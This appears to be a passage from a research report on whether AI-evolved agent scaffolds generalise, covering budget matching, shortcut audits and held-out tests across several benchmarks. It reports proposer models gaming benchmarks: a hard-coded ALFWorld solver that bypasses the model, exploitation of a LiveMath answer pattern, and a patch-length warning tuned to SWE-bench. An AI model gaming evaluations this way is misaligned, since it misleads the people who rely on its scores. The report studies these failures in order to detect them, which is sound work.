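The objection is right that human design remains, but each new task can still require less of it. Zhang and colleagues' proposer improved scaffolds for 21 unfamiliar puzzle families without anyone writing a solving strategy for each one. Every family still needed a description and a grader. Graders are easy to build for puzzles that a program can check, but *ARC-AGI-3* points out that they are expensive to build in many other fields, where most of the human work may remain.

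## Checking whether the learned structure generalises

Suppose an agent revises its scaffold and its score rises by 30 points. The new scaffold may be better on new tasks too, or it may contain answers to the test tasks, call the model many more times, or include a fix a developer made partway through. We can't tell from the score alone which of these explains the gain, whichever method produced the scaffold.

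### The procedure

Checking a claimed gain takes five steps:

1. Divide the tasks before learning starts. The agent learns on the search set, a validation set can help choose between candidate scaffolds, and nobody uses the held-out set until the end. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) also tests the final scaffold on other datasets. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent is a game it has never played, because new levels of a familiar game share its rules.
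2. Freeze the learned scaffold. Run it and the original several times on the held-out tasks, and report how much the scores vary.
3. Give the original scaffold the same computation and feedback, for instance by letting it attempt each task as many times as the learned one does.
4. Read the learned scaffold, disable anything that exploits a quirk of the test tasks, and run it again.
5. Count the changes that people made during learning, and those they had to make to move the agent to a new environment.

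### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, turn budget matching and shortcut removal into a calculation. They compare four scaffolds around the same frozen model. In an invented example, the scores are:

| Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, $H_0$ | 40 |
| Original with as much computation as the evolved one, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ | 48 |
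| Evolved, with its shortcuts disabled, $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ | 55 |
| Evolved, $\hat H$ | 70 |

If $S$ is the score, the gain has three parts:

$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0) = 48 - 40 = 8$$

$$O = S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) = 70 - 55 = 15$$

$$G = S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) = 55 - 48 = 7$$

Of the 30 points, 8 come from computation and 15 from overfitting. The remaining 7 are the most that could generalise, because the audit may have missed some shortcuts.

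The method first tests whether the total gain is statistically significant, and stops if it isn't. An analysis agent then compares how many model calls or tokens the original and evolved scaffolds use, and proposes a way to match them. For instance, if the evolved scaffold makes ten times as many calls, the original might attempt each task ten times and take a majority vote. The agent also looks for shortcuts in the evolved code and prompts, and disables each one with the smallest possible change. A person reviews the budget match and the list of shortcuts.

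Ding and colleagues keep each published share between 0% and 100%, which can hide part of the effect of computation. For example, if disabling the shortcuts had lowered the score to 45, the parts would be 25 points for overfitting, 8 for computation and −3 for the remainder. The published shares would be 83%, 17% and 0%, even though computation alone would reproduce 27% of the gain.

The analysis covered 25 settings, each combining a model, a benchmark and a search method. The search methods were Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering and SkillOpt, which revises only a written skill. In the 21 settings with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and computation for 14%. Together they explained more than half the gain in 14 settings.

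These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Grouping the published shares by benchmark gives:

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath, multiple-choice research mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE, creative associations | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

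ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 settings. With more software tasks, the average share of overfitting would have been much lower.

The most extreme case is an ALFWorld scaffold that Meta-Harness evolved for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that had solved none of the search games. The scaffold grew from 66 to 503 lines and solved all of those games without calling the model. The proposer, Opus 4.8, had written a complete program for the benchmark, with a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, text patterns that match the task descriptions, and recipes such as using the fridge to cool something.

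This program also solved 93.3% of 120 held-out games, many of which used task types or rooms that Ding and colleagues had kept out of the search set. From the held-out test alone, its generalisation would have seemed excellent. The search games involved placing, cleaning and heating objects but not cooling them, so the fridge recipe probably came from what Opus 4.8 already knew about ALFWorld.

Every part of the LiveMath dataset has the same flaw. In 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option is always the right answer, and all three search methods found the pattern. With the smallest model, the evolved scaffold correctly answered all 53 test questions that include the option, but only 22 of the other 71.

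Some of the mechanisms learned on SWE-bench look useful elsewhere. One notifies the model when its edit changes no files, which would help in any code repository. But another warns the model if its patch adds 12 or more lines, because successful fixes in this benchmark tend to be short. That warning could make the model cut a correct longer fix.

A gain with a large remainder may still not transfer. For two models on SWE-bench, the audit found neither shortcuts nor extra computation, so each model's whole gain counted as remainder. Yet both evolved scaffolds did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The gains were equivalent to only four and six of the 48 search tasks, so luck may explain them.

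Choosing the final scaffold with a validation set raised the held-out score in ten of 16 Meta-Harness settings and lowered it in the other six.

### Scaffold search against repeated attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared scaffold search with simpler ways of spending the same budget. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the 89 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method had a budget of five attempts per task:

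- Repeated sampling makes five independent attempts.
- Sequential refinement shows the model a summary of its previous attempt before the next one.
- Scaffold search revises one scaffold for all the tasks. Wang and colleagues used Agentic Harness Engineering, but switched off the agent that looks up other people's designs.
- Per-task revision changes the scaffold separately for each task.

| Method | No tests available: final answer correct | Tests available: at least one of five attempts correct |
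|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | n/a |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold search | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Per-task revision | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Scaffold search came last in both comparisons. Without tests, it did slightly worse than making no changes. The budget also excluded the work of writing the revisions, so counting that work would put scaffold search further behind.

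Wang and colleagues also report a much larger gap with tests, 82.0% against 69.7%. That comparison is less fair, because the first figure is the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts, while the second is the success rate of a single attempt.

Repeated sampling needs five attempts at every new task and some way to recognise the correct one. A scaffold search takes a lot of compute, but it is done only once, and a good scaffold would then help with every later task in a single attempt. Scoring below repeated sampling on the search tasks would therefore matter little if the evolved scaffold did well on new ones.

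To test whether the learned scaffold generalises, Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a scaffold and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With only 34 tasks and two runs, the test could easily miss a gain of two or three points, but a large gain is unlikely. Doubling the budget for Opus 4.6 didn't help either.

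### Self-revision in ARC-AGI-3

The same researchers found a clear benefit in ARC-AGI-3. They started from VISTA (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a hand-written scaffold designed for visual games. VISTA shows the model images of the game, stores every frame, and lets the model reopen old frames and enlarge parts of them. The model can also keep one file of notes about the game in general and another about the current level. With Claude Opus 5, VISTA scored 100 on the 25 public games.

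Wang and colleagues used weaker models, so that there was room for improvement, and allowed up to 2,000 actions per game.

| What the agent could revise | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VISTA without its notes) | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, skills, tools and hooks (code that runs automatically) | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With Opus 4.8, full self-revision scored higher than the fixed scaffold in 19 games, lower in four and the same in two. A difference this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

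The tools often corrected the agent's mistakes about what it saw. In the game tr87, where the player matches symbols, GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged the size of the symbols when it could revise only its notes. It spent well over a thousand actions trying combinations on the second level and never solved it. When it could write tools, it wrote code that extracted each symbol's exact pixels and compared symbols after rotation and reflection. It then finished that level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256.

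However, the budget was equal only in game actions. The self-revising Opus 4.8 also ran its own tools about 130 times per game, and neither the action limit nor the ARC-AGI-3 score counts those calls, so by this report's definition the experiment matched feedback but not computation.

The full version also gave the agent the new ability to write and run code that reads the frames. People supplied that ability, and it can be powerful without any gradual self-improvement, as the Duke harness showed in a variant of tr87. A fixed scaffold with a code interpreter would have been a better baseline for measuring what the agent gained by saving and revising its tools.

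A second experiment used a stricter budget, giving each method 12 hours, including any time spent revising the scaffold. The agent had to write a program to play each of five EdgeBench games, including NetHack and a theme-park simulator. Self-revision raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. It did better in seven of the ten combinations of game and model. Self-revision therefore still helped when total time was limited, though much less than in ARC-AGI-3.

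### Why the two benchmarks gave different results

Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for a scaffold to help. Current models already solve most of the tasks with a shell and a short prompt, and the remaining failures may come from the limits of the model. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, has unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback, and a tool can fix many of the agent's problems there.

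The experiments also tested the scaffold differently. On Terminal-Bench, a single scaffold was tested on held-out tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent revised its scaffold during a game and was scored on that same game. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since per-task revision on Terminal-Bench also scored slightly below the best of the simpler methods, with or without tests. But it does mean the rise from 43.3 to 77.5 on ARC-AGI-3 is not evidence of transfer between games, and Wang and colleagues say they weren't looking for a scaffold that transfers.

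In tr87, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 17 tools, roughly one for each level layout, with names such as `level3_parse` and `level5_data`. These tools would be of little use in a maze. The agent's method of comparing symbols after rotation might help in another symbol game, but the experiment didn't test this.

Rules learned in one level of a game may not transfer to the next. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that completed the first level of the game wa30 by treating certain objects as pushable boxes. It relied on the same idea in the second level and failed.

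To test transfer, researchers could let the agent play some of the games, freeze everything it had learned, and then have it play the others. They could compare its performance with that of the same agent starting those other games with an empty memory.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, ran this kind of test with the grid puzzles of the first ARC benchmark. The agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, with each rule returning several times in new puzzles. It pays one point for each wrong answer and each worked example it requests, and 16 if it fails the puzzle. The researchers then freeze it and measure the share of cost that its learning saves:

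$$\text{saving} = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

where $U$ is its cost and $U_0$ is the cost of the same agent without anything it learned. If learning cuts the cost from 8 points per puzzle to 6, the saving is 0.25.

| What the agent kept | Saving on new puzzles with familiar rules | Saving on puzzles with unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash: one stored program per rule | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: notes and programs in a self-revising scaffold, with expert instructions | 0.74 | 0.07 |
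| Qwen3.5-9B: trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The scaffold saves a lot when a rule it has stored as a program returns, but its savings on unseen rules are indistinguishable from zero. Training Qwen's weights did improve its results on unseen puzzles, though Qwen learned from a stronger teacher and partly learned how to operate the scaffold. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the scaffold and 31 in a simpler one. After training, it solved about 50 in the scaffold, which is more than it had solved in either before, so its ability to solve puzzles improved too.

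These models are fairly small, and a stronger one might write notes that transfer better. Han and colleagues also applied VISTA to other browser games and visual puzzles with little adaptation, and it beat minimal scaffolds on them. This is evidence that the human-designed scaffold works across games, but we can't infer from it whether notes from one game help in the next.

### Methods built to generalise

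Developers of newer search methods reply that earlier searches overfitted because of how they were run, and that better rules can reduce the problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, restrict what the proposer may write. Their system, HarnessCompass, forbids edits that name a particular task, test or private function, and code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. The proposer must consider whether an edit would still help with an unfamiliar software library. It must put advice in the prompt or memory, and any new code must perform an action, such as running a test.

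HarnessCompass also asks the agent where the scaffold hindered it, and keeps only complaints that the record of the attempt supports. It revises the written guidance and the code separately, then merges the useful edits from both.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 unseen. GPT-5.4 played every role.

| Scaffold | 50 search tasks | 450 unseen tasks | Iterations |
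|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 51.6% | 0 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 63.0% | 54.7% | 20 |
| HarnessCompass, restrictions only | 62.0% | 58.4% | 2 |
| With the agent's feedback added | 66.0% | 55.8% | 12 |
| With separate revision and merging (full system) | 66.0% | 60.4% | 5 |

The full system's gain of 8.8 points is about 40 more solved tasks, too many to attribute to chance. Most of the gain came from the restrictions. With the agent's feedback added, the search score rose by four points but the score on unseen tasks fell by 2.6, so a developer who looked only at the search set would have chosen the worse scaffold.

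Without further changes, the finished scaffold also raised a different model's score on the unseen tasks, taking Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6%.

This is good evidence that scaffold search can help with new tasks. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare HarnessCompass with repeated sampling, so we don't know how much of the gain could have come from extra computation alone. The restrictions are instructions in the proposer's prompt, so enforcement depends on the proposer's judgement. The unseen tasks also come from the same 12 Python projects as the search tasks, and 231 of the 500 are from the web framework Django.

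Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, tested on tasks less similar to the search tasks. They searched on Python tasks, then tested the results on newer Python tasks and on 107 still newer tasks in five languages, only 20 of them in Python. Meta-Harness gained 5.2 points on the first test and 1.2 on the second. Their own system, VERSE, lets the proposer try an edit on a few tasks before submitting it, and also revises the proposer's tools and instructions. Meta-Harness with VERSE added scored 8.3 points above the original scaffold on the first test and 10.3 on the second. Three other search methods also beat the original scaffold on the second test when VERSE was added to them.

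The experiment included only one search per method, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. In the logs of 18 runs, half of all the changes in validation results did not happen again on a rerun, so a search can easily be misled about which edits help. Counting only the changes that did happen again, edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134.

A large average gain on new benchmarks can come from a single repair. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had models revise a 49-line scaffold using tasks from five benchmarks at once. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 12.5 points higher on average than the original on five other benchmarks. Almost all of the gain came from one benchmark, where the original often crashed because search results were too long for the model's input. Shortening the results raised the score from 34% to 90%. The average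 gain on the remaining four was 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The repair generalises because long outputs cause trouble in many environments. But established scaffolds already include it, and the hand-written Codex scaffold scored about the same as the evolved one. Xu's results also help explain why Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no held-out gain on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffolds gained 18 points on held-out tasks from that benchmark, but Xu's starting scaffold had no limit on output length or command time, and a search can improve a scaffold much more when it starts with such basic faults.

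Some researchers instead restrict the search itself. *EMHO* (2026), a study of agents that navigate and handle objects, found that search scores sometimes kept rising while held-out scores levelled off or fell. *RRSI* (2026) restricts both the proposals and the choice between them, and reports better results on held-out tasks and other benchmarks, at a lower running cost, than an unrestricted search.

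### Counting human interventions

People may also improve the learning procedure after watching it fail, and a description of the final run can omit this. In Xu's early trials, the scaffold filled with patterns that held only for single tasks. Xu then limited how many lines each revision could add, from 500 in the first to 100 in the fifth. The limit contains no facts about any benchmark, but it is still human-in-the-loop scaffolding because a person saw the overfitting and changed the procedure to reduce it.

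A few sentences of instruction on how to use a memory can matter more than the memory itself. In Continual-ARC, GLM-5.3 Flash saved 25% of the cost on familiar rules when left to decide what to store. It saved 74% when Lenton and colleagues gave it a strategy in the prompt, which was to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it.

Separate counts of the changes made during learning and the changes needed for each new environment are useful, and the second is more informative about generality. Hypothetical Minds needed new rules, features and action functions for each game, while the HarnessCompass scaffold moved to another model without edits. A third count, of changes made after anyone has seen the held-out results, should be zero, because any such change makes the held-out tasks part of the search.

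### What the tests can miss

Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on what the agent is for. AutoHarness also produced programs that play without calling a model, but this was intentional, because such programs are cheap to run and reliable. The 503-line program could reasonably please someone who only wanted to solve ALFWorld games, but it would be nearly useless outside that simulator to someone who wanted a better household agent.

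Individual lines can be just as hard to classify. Cooling food in a fridge works in most kitchens, while matching the exact wording of ALFWorld's instructions works only in ALFWorld. Ding and colleagues have a person review each decision, which should catch careless mistakes, but reviewers with different purposes could still divide the same gain differently. Published results should list the mechanisms the audit disabled so that readers can dispute particular choices.

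Matching the budget also involves judgement. In one CREATE setting, the evolved scaffold made about 2.4 times as many calls as the original, and the matched baseline got three attempts. Rounding up to three slightly overstates how much of the gain comes from extra computation.

Unseen tasks may also share the flaws of the seen ones, as LiveMath's do. Keeping tasks secret prevents an agent from memorising them but doesn't fix these flaws. Rodionov notes that only the private ARC-AGI-3 games can directly test how well his agent generalises, since he developed it on a public game. But the private games have the same grid, controls and designers as the public ones, so a high score would not show that the agent could learn a game with a different interface.

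A stronger test changes the environment in a way the scaffold's author could not have expected. In ALFWorld, a researcher could rename the fridge, or make the microwave cool things and the fridge heat them. The 503-line program would probably fail, because it cannot learn a new name or recipe. An agent that learns from feedback would also fail at first, but it should recover, and the number of attempts it needs would measure how well it learns.
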